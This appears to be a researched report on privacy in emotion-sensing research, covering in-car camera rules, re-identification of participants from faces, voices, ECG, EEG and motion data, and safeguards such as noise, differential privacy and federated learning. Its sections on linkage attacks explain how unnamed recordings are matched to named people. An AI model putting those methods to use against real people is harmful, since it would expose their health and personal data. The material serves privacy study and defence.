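Emotion accounts for about 2% of crashes and distraction for about a third, if these states really cause the extra risk. Researchers kept footage of ordinary driving because they needed to know how often drivers are calm or distracted when nothing goes wrong. A random sample of short clips would be enough for this, though, so that need does not by itself justify keeping every trip for decades.

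The safety case is much stronger for monitoring where drivers look than for inferring their emotions. Trucking companies also have reasons to save video, such as coaching drivers and clearing those wrongly blamed for a crash. But a system can warn drivers to look back at the road without storing any video.

### Rules for cameras in cars

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. A drowsiness system can work from steering alone, but a distraction system has to follow the driver's gaze, which in practice requires a camera. Above 50 km/h, the distraction system must warn a driver who has looked away for about three and a half seconds.

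The regulation forbids these systems to record continuously or keep more data than they need. They must process the data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and give no third party access to it. In *EU's Driver-Monitoring Camera Mandate Raises Red Flags on Surveillance Creep*, Eastman (2026) questions who ultimately controls information gathered inside a car. The regulation largely resolves this concern for the mandatory warnings, but a separate camera that an employer or carmaker adds for another purpose falls under general data protection law instead.

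Carmakers are also adding cabin cameras because of safety ratings, which are voluntary but which they compete to score well on, aiming for five stars. Since 2023, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, has awarded points for systems that watch the driver directly, and its 2026 tests give driver monitoring more weight.

California regulates footage from in-car cameras but does not require the cameras. Since 2024, manufacturers must clearly tell buyers of new cars about cameras that film the cabin, and may not sell the recordings or use them for advertising. Sharing footage or retrieving it from the car generally requires the owner's consent, which does little to protect passengers. An older California rule covers event recorders mounted on the windscreen, including those in company vehicles. These may save no more than 30 seconds before and after a trigger such as a crash. A notice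 must warn passengers that the device may record their conversation, and employees can request free copies of the recordings.

In 2021 Congress told the US road safety regulator to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers, and the regulator missed its November 2024 deadline. Such technology could use cameras or alcohol sensors. Neither the 2021 law nor any other federal law has an equivalent of the EU's requirement to delete the data.

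## Can people be identified from recordings that carry no names?

People can often be identified from recordings that carry no names if someone has a named recording of the same person to compare. Faces are the easiest to match, followed by voices. Heartbeats, brain activity and movement are harder, but researchers have matched all of them. Replacing names with codes, as the K-EmoCon team did, does not change the face or heartbeat in the recording.

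### What an attacker needs

Re-identification means finding out who a person is in data that carries no name. The usual method is a linkage attack, which compares a sample from a known person with the records in an unnamed dataset. Suppose a university shares pulse recordings from a stress study, and a manager has one employee's pulse recording from a workplace fitness scheme. The manager compares it with every coded recording in the study and finds that participant 12's is by far the closest. The manager can now link the employee's name to everything filed under that code, such as answers about depression.

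Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* that matching alone is not re-identification, because somebody also has to supply a name. Software might show that one unnamed person took part in two studies without revealing who that person is. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) call the detection of such unique patterns "pseudo-reidentification" in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*. Many papers about identifying people from body signals show only that software can tell the participants apart.

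*Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways an attacker could get named samples of smartwatch data. Users may publish their workouts through a fitness app, or the company that stores the data may leak it. The attacker may also read data from a stolen watch, intercept its Bluetooth link, or work for the company that collected the data.

The most likely holder of a named sample from a student, patient or driver is often their own institution. A university has student photographs and lecture recordings, a clinic has ECGs filed under patients' names, and a haulage firm may have months of video from the cab. Chikwetu and colleagues imagine an employer learning of an employee's hidden HIV diagnosis through data shared by a stroke study.

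An attacker may not need the body signal to identify someone. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinical scores rarely identify participants, but that details such as age and sex do so more often because many people in a small sample have a unique combination of them. If everyone in a dataset has the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a person took part can learn that person's diagnosis without finding their file.

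### Faces and voices

Faces are easy to match to names because so many people have named photographs online. Search engines such as PimEyes take a picture of a stranger and return web pages that show the same face. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a pair of camera glasses to PimEyes and used them to find the names of strangers in public.

People can be identified from even a crude image of their face. Pernet and colleagues describe an experiment with 182 people in which software rebuilt faces from MRI scans of the head and compared them with photographs. Free software ranked the right person first in up to 59% of cases, and commercial systems did so in 92–98%. A rebuilt face has no hair or skin colour, so an ordinary video frame should be easier to match.

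That experiment, however, used few candidates, and the right photograph was always among them. The same paper reports estimates for larger numbers of candidates, using scans from which researchers had already removed the face. The last two columns compare these estimates with guessing.

| Possible matches | Right person found | By guessing | Times better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 0.64% | 15 |
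| 6,500 | 0.8% | 0.015% | 52 |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 260 |

Searching a whole city this way would be close to useless, but an attacker rarely starts with that many people. Someone who already knows that a participant studied at one university in one year has a much shorter list of candidates, and a weak match can shorten it further.

Replacing participants' names with codes does little to hide their identities from anyone who has the shoulder pain videos, the released K-EmoCon footage or the Madrid presentations, because the faces are unaltered.

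Speaker recognition software compares voice prints calculated from a few seconds of speech. Developers usually report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the software accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects the right person. Random guessing gives 50%. Since about 2020, good systems have scored below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard test built from celebrity interviews.

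A voice-matching system with a 1% error rate would produce about 100 false matches, along with the true one, when comparing one unnamed voice with 10,000 named ones. Comparing that voice with those of 30 colleagues would usually produce no false matches. Distress can change how people sound, which may make an interview about depression harder to match with a cheerful voicemail greeting. But a friend could still recognise a participant in the DAIC-WOZ interviews by their voice or story, even though the researchers silenced identifying words.

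### Matching a pulse by stretching time

There is no public search engine for pulses or sweat, so researchers have mostly tested whether these signals can be matched to a person at all. Lange and colleagues did this with WESAD, a dataset widely used to develop stress detectors. Fifteen people wore a wristband that measured pulse, sweat, skin temperature and movement during a neutral period, funny videos, a stress test and a guided meditation, which gave about 36 minutes of data per person.

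The attack uses dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two series that follow the same pattern at slightly different speeds. It may pair one reading with several readings in the other series. Every reading must have at least one partner, and the pairs must move forward in time. The distance between series C and Q is the total difference under the best allowed pairing:

DTW(C, Q) = min over pairings φ of Σ d(cᵢ, qⱼ), summed over the pairs (i, j) in φ

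Here d is the difference between two readings. Suppose an attacker has the sample 1, 3, 1, 1 from a known person and wants to know which of two participants that person is.

| | Readings | Distance position by position | Distance with warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 0 |
| Participant B | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 |

Participant A's series has the same peak as the sample, one step later. Warping pairs the sample's first 1 with both of A's opening 1s, the 3 with the 3, and the sample's last two 1s with A's final 1, so every difference is zero. Each 2 in B's series differs by 1 from every reading in the sample, so B's total difference is at least 2. Warping therefore matches the sample to A, whereas a position-by-position comparison would match it to B.

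In the most successful version of the attack, the team cut each participant's recording into overlapping slices as long as the sample. For each sensor, they took the distance from the sample to the closest slice, then averaged these distances across the sensors and ranked the participants by that average. A 16-second sample was enough to rank the right person first for all 15 participants.

To test a larger group, the team generated 10,000 simulated people from the 15 real ones. The attack again found the right person every time, though it needed about nine minutes of signal. Each search took 122 seconds on a single processor core, so an attacker would not need much computing power.

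The way the team built the test probably explains much of these perfect scores. They cut each sample out of the recording it was supposed to match and discarded only about 16 seconds on either side. Skin temperature and sweat change slowly, so the readings just beyond the gap would look much like the sample. A real attacker would more often have a sample from another day, with the wristband in a slightly different place.

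To save time, the team also condensed every 1,000 readings into one, which reduced a 16-second sample to a single value per signal. That left nothing to warp and erased the shape of individual heartbeats, which last about a second. The match must therefore have rested on the general level of each signal, which could be a personal trait or could reflect how tightly the band was worn that day.

The results for single sensors are mixed on whether recordings capture a lasting personal trait. Sweat alone identified participants 99% of the time when the team compared a sample with slices of recordings, but only 7% of the time, no better than guessing, when they compared it with whole recordings. A lasting trait should have helped at least a little in both tests, and pulse alone did succeed in both.

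The WESAD results are therefore convincing evidence that someone can link two pieces of the same session. That could matter if a participant wore their own smartwatch during a study and its data later leaked. The results are much weaker evidence on whether a pulse recorded in March would reveal who took part in a study in October. Adding noise to the signals made the attack much less accurate, but it also made stress detection somewhat worse.

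### How many matches would be right?

The WESAD attack mostly assumed that the person was in the dataset. A real-world attacker may not know this, and so may match the sample with a stranger. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, combining five public ECG collections, most of them from heart patients. The abstract gives 109 participants, but the collections add up to 106.

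The team trained a neural network on part of the data, then tested it on new eight-second stretches of ECG. The network assigned each stretch to a person, or labelled it "unknown" if its confidence fell below a threshold. The main result, 85% re-identification accuracy, is the share of stretches assigned correctly, not the share of people who lost their anonymity. Accuracy was 74% in the scenario that the team considers realistic, where the attacker doesn't know who is in the dataset.

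At the threshold the team reports as optimal, the network wrongly matched 15.6% of unknown people to someone in the dataset and missed 12.8% of the people who were in it. How much an attacker could trust a match depends on how many of the people checked are in the dataset:

share of matches that are right = k(1 − m) / [k(1 − m) + (1 − k)f]

Here k is the share of people checked who are in the dataset, m is the share of those in the dataset that the network misses (0.128), and f is the share of those outside it that the network wrongly matches (0.156). The table shows the results for an attacker who checks 1,000 people.

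| People who are in the dataset | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 436 | 78 | 85% |
| 100 | 87 | 140 | 38% |
| 10 | 9 | 154 | 5% |

If 100 of the 1,000 people were in the dataset, most matches would be wrong. The number of true matches is also an upper bound, because it counts everyone the network correctly recognised as being in the dataset, even though it may have picked the wrong record for some of them. Elsewhere the paper gives error rates of 12% and 18% instead of 15.6% and 12.8%, which would raise the share of correct matches only to 43%.

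False matches can cause harm. An insurer that ran this search would wrongly connect 140 people with somebody else's heart disease, and they might never find out why their premiums had gone up. False matches also give participants in the dataset some protection, since a cautious attacker could not be sure of any single match.

This protection disappears if the attacker knows that a person took part. A student who saw a classmate put on a sensor only has to distinguish that classmate's recording from those of the other participants. In small studies on one campus or ward, many people may know who some of the participants are.

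The ECG study has the same weakness as the WESAD attack, in that the attacker's samples came from the same collections as the targets. The five collections also used different equipment and sampling rates, which ranged from 128 to 1,000 readings per second. Even though the team converted all the recordings to the same rate, the network may have learned to recognise the collection as well as the person.

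### What 72 wearables studies found

Chikwetu and colleagues gathered 72 studies, published up to April 2022, that identified people from wearable sensors. Seventeen used EEG, fifteen used motion sensors and eight used ECG. Of the 57 studies that reported how often the software picked the right person, all but four reported 86–100%. The half that reported how much data this took used between 1 and 300 seconds.

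People in a group of 46 could be identified about 95% of the time from two seconds of data from a single-electrode headset. Ten seconds of walking with a motion-sensing wristband was enough to identify everyone in a group of 30. Another team reached 99% accuracy in a group of 20 who listened to their favourite songs, a task similar to one an emotion researcher might set.

The reviewers accepted only studies that demonstrated identification, so they would have excluded any that tried and failed. The samples were also small, with fewer than 100 participants in 68 of the 72 studies and 421 in the largest. The four larger studies had similar results to the rest, which suggests that the method still works with a few hundred people, but a national database would include far more.

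People can also be identified from recordings in emotion datasets. DEAP is a widely used collection of brain and body signals from people watching music videos. *Affective EEG-Based Person Identification Using the Deep Learning Approach* (2018) reports a neural network that identified DEAP participants from their EEG 99.9–100% of the time. Earlier work had found that changes in emotion interfered with identification, but this network overcame the problem. Hallaj and colleagues list an accuracy of 94% for identifying people from ECGs in DREAMER, another emotion dataset.

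According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), one method for identifying people reached 97% on two small datasets, one of 20 people watching a video and the other of 12 people driving. In *PhysioGait*, OSullivan and Alam (2022) reached 89–93% by combining pulse, sweat and movement signals from the wrist, on datasets as small as five people.

Researchers sometimes share processed features instead of the raw signal, but people can be identified from these too. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) found that an attacker could use features extracted by large EEG models to link an unnamed recording to a person, but only if the attacker's reference set already contained that person.

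### Gaze and head motion

Virtual reality headsets track how people move their heads and hands, and these movements can identify them. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied recordings from more than 55,000 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. After training on about five minutes of movement per player, their software picked the right player out of the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73% of the time from ten seconds.

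This is the best evidence that people can be identified by their movements in a very large group. But everyone was playing the same energetic game, so the result may not apply to someone who sits still and talks.

Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) built the *InterView-C* dataset by interviewing 27 people in VR, where both speakers appeared as avatars. The headsets tracked gaze, facial movements, heads, bodies and hands. The questions covered income, conflicts in relationships and traits such as narcissism, so a participant who was identified could be badly embarrassed.

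The team withheld the audio, replaced names in the transcripts, and shares the rest only under an agreement that forbids re-identification. They accept that head and hand motion alone can identify VR users, but argue that an attacker would need another motion recording of the same person. That is an obstacle for most attackers today, though less so for a company that runs VR games and stores its customers' movement data.

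Gaze can also help identify people, because individuals differ in how their eyes jump between points. Identification from gaze usually works best with an eye tracker fast enough to follow these jumps. InterView-C logged signals about 18 times a second, which Schrottenbacher and colleagues consider too slow for this. Its gaze data are therefore probably less useful for identifying people than its head movement data.

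### Would these attacks work outside research?

Sceptics first object that the test groups are small. Accuracy can fall quickly as a group grows, as it does when people are identified from the way they drive. In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026), one neural network's accuracy fell from 87% with nine people to 66% with 54. The best of the five methods was still right 91% of the time with 54 people, and the Beat Saber result shows that some kinds of data can identify people in far larger groups. The objection holds for pulse and sweat, because nobody has yet shown comparable results with thousands of real people.

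The objection about same-session samples is more serious. According to *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026), most ECG identification studies still take the known and unknown samples from one session, and results get worse when the samples come from different sessions. EEG results also get worse across sessions, because electrodes move, skin changes and people get tired. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), one method's equal error rate rose from 7.6% within a session to 35.4% across sessions (guessing would give 50%).

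Other studies have matched recordings of the same person made on different days. Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained software on one session of EEG from 54 people imagining hand movements and tested it on another. It assigned 91% of short recordings to the right person, compared with 1.9% for guessing. The task was not emotional, and both sessions used the same equipment. Chikwetu and colleagues describe a small study in which software recognised five firefighters from single heartbeats, nearly without error, up to six months after the training data were recorded.

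Sceptics also point out that almost nobody is known to have made such an attack outside research. Pernet and colleagues explain why for brain data. Through surveys and discussions, experts rated 34 types of data for how easily someone could single out a person and how easily they could name them. They classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans of the head as identifiable, because these show the face. They called raw EEG "distinctive", scoring it 3 out of 5 for singling people out and 2 for naming them, because there are few public databases of named people's brain activity to compare it with. Hallaj and colleagues likewise describe the chance of an outsider re-identifying research participants as minimal.

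This seems right for an outsider who has only a downloaded EEG file. But the experts have reason to favour sharing, since they work with this kind of data themselves, and they rated brain data without the age, sex and test scores that usually come with it. They note that hospital databases could supply names but that hospitals control access to them. That is less reassuring when the person trying to identify a patient works at the hospital.

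The lack of known attacks is also only weak evidence that none have happened. A manager who looked up an employee in a dataset would have no reason to tell anyone, and the employee would see only the consequences. Criminals, however, have easier ways to learn secrets. The Vastaamo hacker stole therapy notes that already had names on them, so there was no need to identify anyone from a heartbeat recording.

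### What changes with time

Even if an attempt to identify someone from a recording fails today, the recording may still be in circulation when a better method is developed. Wang and colleagues applied five methods to the same kind of ECG data. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, identified people correctly 33% of the time. An older neural network reached 72%, and their own newer one reached 85%.

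Named samples are also becoming more common. Lange and colleagues cite sales of 165 million smartwatches in 2023, and each watch can produce a pulse record tied to a customer account. People whose pulse is in a dataset may therefore lack the protection that EEG participants get from the shortage of named EEG samples. EEG participants could lose that protection too if headsets became a common consumer product.

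People can change a leaked password but not the shape of their heartbeat or the way they walk, which is the main reason to treat body signals more cautiously than other coded data. Bodies change with age, though, and that offers some protection. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) reports a study that compared EEG recordings made up to several years apart. The equal error rate was 6.7% after a day and 7.2% in the second month, and stayed fairly stable into the third year. It then rose to 24.6% in the fourth year and 47.5% in the fifth, which is close to guessing.

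An old EEG may therefore become harder to match with a new one, although an attacker who holds a named recording from the same period would not have this problem. Video of a face stays identifiable for longer, because someone who took part in a study at 20 will probably still have photographs from that age online at 40, and a face search engine needs only one of them.

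## How much can researchers avoid collecting, keeping and sharing?

Researchers can avoid sharing much of what they record, but they can rarely avoid collecting more than they need, because most sensors pick up several things at once. Removing the surplus afterwards usually makes emotion recognition less accurate, since the features of a face or voice that show emotion often also identify the person. Other measures, such as restricting who gets a copy, leave the recording intact but depend on people following rules.

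### What else is in a face video

A team that films faces to study pain needs to record only the movements of a few muscles. The video also shows who the participant is and may show a tremor or a drooping eyelid, the room, and anyone who walks past. The participant's pulse can also be measured from it.

With each heartbeat, more blood flows through the skin of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin briefly reflects slightly less, and the camera records a change in colour too small to see. To measure heart rate, software can average the colour of the skin in every frame, follow this average over time, and filter out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. The strongest remaining rhythm is the pulse. If the colour rises and falls 1.2 times a second, the heart rate is 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats per minute.

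In *SCAMPS*, McDuff, Wander and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to measure pulse from video frames of only 72 by 72 pixels. Its average error was about 5 beats per minute on two collections of real videos. Shrinking a video therefore does not necessarily remove the pulse, although heavy compression often does. The team warns that cameras make it easier to take such measurements without people's knowledge, and that researchers should always get consent first. Participants who agree to have their expressions analysed may not realise that the video also records their pulse.

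The simplest way to collect less data is to choose a sensor that captures less about a person, such as a wristband instead of a camera. Research on facial expression needs a camera, though, so the team has to decide what to do with the video.

### Sharing measurements instead of video

Researchers can extract the measurements they need and discard the images. The FacePsy system did this on the phones of 25 people for four weeks. The front camera switched on when a participant did certain things, such as opening an app. The phone estimated the strength of 12 facial muscle movements, whether the person was smiling, how open the eyes were, the angle of the head, and the positions of 133 points on the face. It sent these numbers to the researchers and deleted the images within about ten seconds.

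Islam and Bae used the measurements to distinguish depressive episodes from other periods. Their model ranked a depressive period above a non-depressive one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when tested on people outside its training data. This rose to 81% when the training data included other days from the same person. The better result required more data from each participant, which works against data minimisation.

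Nobody can measure how much deleting the images reduced accuracy, because they no longer exist to train a model for comparison. An earlier system, MoodCapture, analysed photographs of 177 people and reached a balanced accuracy of 61%, but the two studies used different participants and measures, so the figures are not comparable.

Deleting the images also makes the software's mistakes permanent. If it misjudges older people's eyebrows, nobody can check the images and correct the readings, as the coders of the shoulder pain videos could. Later researchers are limited to the measurements the first team chose. For example, they could not calculate the shoulder pain score from a dataset that left out nose wrinkling.

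FacePsy's 133 points still describe the shape of a face, so they may help to identify someone. FacePsy limited the data that left the phone, but it did not reduce how often the camera was on. A laboratory study might film someone for half an hour, while FacePsy filmed people throughout their daily lives, and presumably filmed anyone who borrowed the phone.

### Blurring or replacing the face

Cowell, McGregor and colleagues filmed 19 first appointments in London for *Physiotherapists’ Approaches to Patients’ Concerns in Back Pain Consultations* (2021), a study of how patients voiced their worries. They blurred faces in the published images and acknowledged that readers would have to rely partly on written descriptions for subtle expressions. They kept the videos on a password-protected drive that only the team could open.

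This worked because readers needed only illustrations. The blurred images would be poorly suited to training a pain detector, because blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and wipes out the fine creases around the brow and nose that the detector needs most. A blurred video that hides signs of pain may still reveal the heart rate, since the first step in reading a pulse from video is to average the colour of the skin.

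Software can instead replace the face with another one that copies its movements. Tests on drivers found that this can preserve eye closure and mouth movement, but some replacements that fooled human viewers did not fool face recognition software. Neither blurring nor replacement hides the voice, the clothes, the room or other people.

### Disguising a voice and keeping its emotion

Voices pose the same problem, and researchers have measured the trade-off more carefully. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2024 contest in which 13 teams submitted 36 systems. Each system had to make a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words and the emotion.

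To test privacy, the organisers simulated an attacker who has named samples of each person's voice and a copy of the disguising software. The attacker disguises the named samples too, and trains a speaker-matching program on disguised speech. The organisers then measured the program's equal error rate, which is 50% if its matches are no better than chance.

To test whether emotion was still recognizable, the researchers ran a recognition program on disguised recordings of actors in conversation. The program labeled each recording neutral, sad, angry or happy. Its score is the percentage of recordings it labeled correctly for each emotion, averaged over the four emotions, so guessing would score 25%.

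| Treatment of the voice | Speaker-matching error (higher is more private) | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 71% |
| New voice, with emotional features copied from the original | 34.5% | 61% |
| Random mixture of voice conversion and resynthesis from text | 41.3% | 47% |
| Software transcribes the words and a synthetic voice reads them out | 49.5% | 31% |

Reading out a transcript hides the speaker almost perfectly because it discards the original pitch, rhythm and loudness, which also carry most of the emotion. The mixed system had the best emotion score among the entries that followed the rules and reached a matching error of at least 40%. *NTU-NPU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024) reports that, across one team's entries, emotion recognition fell from 49% to 38% as the matching error rose from 10% to 43%.

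Another team scored much better, with 61% of emotions recognised and an attacker error rate of 40%, but its privacy score may be too high. The team had not disguised the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have made the attacker too weak.

The averages hide a problem for research on depression, because sadness was the hardest emotion to preserve. For several of the systems, the program recognised almost no sad recordings after treatment. One system also protected women better than men, leaving a matching error of 34% for women but only 20% for men.

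The test may overstate how much disguising voices harms emotion recognition, because the organisers trained the emotion program on undisguised speech. Researchers who trained their own on disguised speech might get better results. But the emotional recordings came from ten actors, and real distress may be subtler. The privacy scores came from audiobook readings, so they do not establish how well the systems would hide the identity of someone in an upsetting interview. Disguising a voice also leaves the words unchanged, and Tomashenko and colleagues point out that a speaker who mentions a name or a location can remain identifiable.

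### Cameras that record only change

Event cameras may avoid collecting some of the surplus. An ordinary camera records the brightness of every pixel many times a second. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when the logarithm of its own brightness changes by more than a set threshold. The signal contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the pixel became lighter or darker. With a threshold of 0.2, a rise in brightness from 100 to 125 triggers a signal, because ln(125/100) = 0.22, but a rise to 110 does not. A motionless face in steady light produces almost no signals, while a smile produces a burst of them along the edges that move.

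Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-DVS*, built a dataset of 13,066 clips recorded with event cameras. They argue that these cameras protect privacy in the hardware because the recordings leave out skin texture and static detail. The cameras also worked in near darkness, at 2 to 5 lux, which could make them useful for monitoring drivers at night.

The privacy argument for event cameras is weaker than it sounds. In 2019 Henri Rebecq and colleagues showed that a neural network can reconstruct fairly ordinary greyscale video from an event camera's signals. Chen and colleagues describe part of their own data as identity-sensitive and prohibit users from trying to identify participants. The emotion clips also come with transcripts and sound, including voices.

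The dataset required a great deal of ordinary video. Faces are hard to locate in a stream of brightness changes, so the team filmed the 15 participants with a normal camera at the same time and found the faces in that footage. The team simulated the other 9,024 event-camera clips from ordinary videos, including some from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and justified this by saying the videos were publicly accessible.

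A finished system might need only the event camera, so this might be necessary only once. But the 15 participants copied muscle movements from demonstration videos, and most or all of the more natural emotion is in the simulated clips. The dataset therefore cannot show how well a real event camera would detect emotions that people feel.

### Fewer readings and no sound

Researchers can also take readings less often. A heart beating 180 times a minute beats three times a second, and software needs more than two readings per beat to count them, so ten readings a second would be enough to measure average heart rate. The wristband in WESAD, the stress dataset from the previous section, took 64 a second. But researchers studying how the gaps between heartbeats vary need much finer timing, because the gaps often differ by only a few hundredths of a second.

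The low logging rate of the InterView-C headsets limits what the recordings can reveal, although it was a feature of the recording system rather than a privacy measure. According to Schrottenbacher and colleagues, the rate is enough to match gaze and expression to spoken words but too slow to capture brief facial events.

Taking fewer readings does not reliably protect people. When Lange and colleagues condensed the wristband readings to save time, their attack became 21% more successful on average. They think condensing smoothed the recordings and made them easier to align. Condensed readings still show each person's general level of sweat or skin temperature. Releasing only changes from that level might protect people better, but this would need testing against an attack.

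The InterView-C team withheld the audio, so other researchers cannot study tone of voice. That matters less for a corpus of survey interviews than it would for a study of distress. Before release, five annotators listened to the recordings and changed about 9% of the words in the automatic transcripts, a check that outsiders cannot repeat. The released files still include answers about gender, partnership, education, occupation and income. With only 27 interviewees, someone who knew a few of these facts about a person might be able to identify them without hearing their voice.

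### Adding noise

Researchers can add random errors, called noise, to the readings before sharing them. Lange and colleagues tested noise against their own attack on the WESAD recordings and measured how much it worsened a model's ability to detect stress. Without noise, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of stressed periods it finds, was 0.88.

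Adding a little noise barely lowered the stress-detection score, which was still 0.87. More noise lowered it to 0.71 and reduced the best attack's success rate at identifying people from 100% to 25%, or to 42% if the attacker knew which sensors worked best. Guessing among 15 people would succeed about 7% of the time. Even with so much noise that stress detection was no better than chance, the attack identified the right person 12–16% of the time.

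This is a useful defence, but the team tested it with the same attacks, without adapting them to the noisy data. Independent errors partly cancel when someone averages many readings, so an attacker with a longer sample might recover some of the lost accuracy. The VoicePrivacy attacker, who retrains on disguised speech, is a better model for such tests.

### Differential privacy and the price of a small study

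Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker will try. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It applies to a procedure M that takes a dataset and publishes something with random noise, such as an average. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

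Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can therefore make any result at most e^ε times more likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose an attacker thinks a participant's heart rate is equally likely to have been 70 or 110. After seeing the published result, the attacker could be at most 73% sure of either, because 2.7 / (2.7 + 1) = 0.73.

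For an average, researchers usually draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak there. The average size of the error equals the distribution's scale:

scale = (most that one person can change the result) / ε

Suppose a team wants to publish participants' mean heart rate. It clips every value to between 40 and 180 beats per minute, so a reading of 190 becomes 180. One person can change the total by at most 140, and the mean of n people by at most 140/n. With ε = 1 and 50 people, the scale of the Laplace noise added for differential privacy is 140/50 = 2.8 beats per minute. With 15 people, as in the WESAD dataset, it is 9.3.

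The noise required grows quickly if the team publishes more than one average. Each release uses up part of the privacy guarantee, so if five averages share a combined ε of 1 equally, each gets only 0.2.

| People in the study | Scale of noise for one average | Chance that noise shifts it by more than 10 beats | Scale for each of five averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.3 | 34% | 47 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3% | 14 |
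| 500 | 0.28 | Practically zero | 1.4 |

If researchers published the average heart rates of 15 people during rest, a funny video, a stress test, meditation and recovery, the noise added for differential privacy would be larger than most differences between those averages. Small affect datasets therefore lose the most accuracy. Clipping heart rates to a narrower range, such as 50 to 120 beats per minute, would halve the noise, but it would also record every rate above 120 as 120, and those rates may belong to the most stressed participants.

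Sharing individual records requires even more noise. Publishing one person's heart rate with the same guarantee would take noise with a scale of 140, which would make the number useless. Differential privacy therefore suits averages and trained models better than shared recordings. Lange and colleagues also used Laplace noise but didn't calculate an ε, so their result covers only the attacks they tried.

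Differential privacy also protects only the people in the dataset. It does not protect people whom others later judge using what they learned from the data. For example, a differentially private stress detector trained on volunteers can still label a student who never took part.

### Training on students' own phones

Federated learning keeps recordings on the devices that made them. A central server sends a copy of the model to each device, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes and sends out the updated model. If three phones return changes of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 for a parameter, the server changes it by +0.2.

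In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025) tested federated learning with 150 students at a university in Ecuador. They connected the system to Moodle, the university's coursework platform. Phones, tablets and laptops analysed the students' faces, voices and written work for states such as stress and motivation, and encrypted the model updates before sending them.

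The system's F1 score was 86%, compared with 89% for DeepFace, which processes data centrally. The gap was largest for anxiety and frustration, which a university would probably most want to notice. These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. When two educational psychologists checked a sample of the system's judgements of written work, they agreed with about 85% of those for happiness but only 70% for anxiety.

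The approach keeps faces and voices off the university's server. It protects written work less, because the forum posts it analyses are already in Moodle's database. Model changes can also reveal the data behind them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from the changes that a device would send. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from doing this, but whoever runs the server still can, unless the system combines the changes from different devices before anyone can read them.

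The larger gap is in what teachers see. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the teachers' reports as anonymous summaries of a class, but their example of the teacher's screen shows one student's forum post labelled "anxiety", with a confidence score. A teacher who reads the forum would often know who wrote it. Students rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5, perhaps because they were thinking about where their recordings went rather than about the labels.

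### Synthetic people

Researchers can also train models on videos of simulated people. McDuff and colleagues made 2,800 videos of computer-generated faces whose skin changes colour with a simulated pulse. The heart rate in each video is known exactly, and no participant has to be filmed.

The network trained on these videos had errors of 4.6 and 5.4 beats per minute on the two collections of real videos, compared with 3.1 and 3.7 for the best method that needed no training data. The team still needed data from real people, using scans of 511 faces to create the artificial skin and real videos to choose the best version of the network.

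Emotion is harder to simulate than a pulse. The artificial faces combine ten muscle movements at random, and the team says the faces are unsuitable for emotion recognition without further validation. To generate a face in pain, someone must first decide what pain looks like, and a model trained on those faces would learn that person's idea of pain. If the designers give every sad person a downturned mouth, the dataset will appear to confirm an assumption that psychologists dispute.

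Chowdhary and colleagues relay two other objections, that synthetic data can retain information about the real people it was based on and that it can become a way around asking for consent. The first applies most strongly to generators trained directly on participants' recordings, because they may reproduce parts of those recordings. It is less serious for faces that artists assemble from licensed scans.

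### Deletion dates and controlled access

A deletion date limits how long anyone can misuse a recording, but it also prevents later research if the data would still have been useful. If the shoulder pain archive had required users to delete the videos ten years after their release in 2011, researchers could not have tested new models on them in 2025.

Teams can set different deletion dates for different files. They could delete the original video once the coding is complete and keep the measurements, or delete background footage within days. They should keep the list that links names to participant codes, separately and securely, for as long as they promise that people can withdraw. Without the list, they may be unable to find the recordings of someone who asks to withdraw.

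Like a withdrawal, a deletion date does not reach stray copies or models already trained on the data.

Controlled access does not reduce accuracy, because approved researchers get the data unaltered. Emo-DVS, InterView-C and several of the clinical datasets use it. It excludes researchers who cannot get approval, and companies where the terms rule out commercial use. It also does not protect anything in the recording from someone who gets access and then breaks the agreement.

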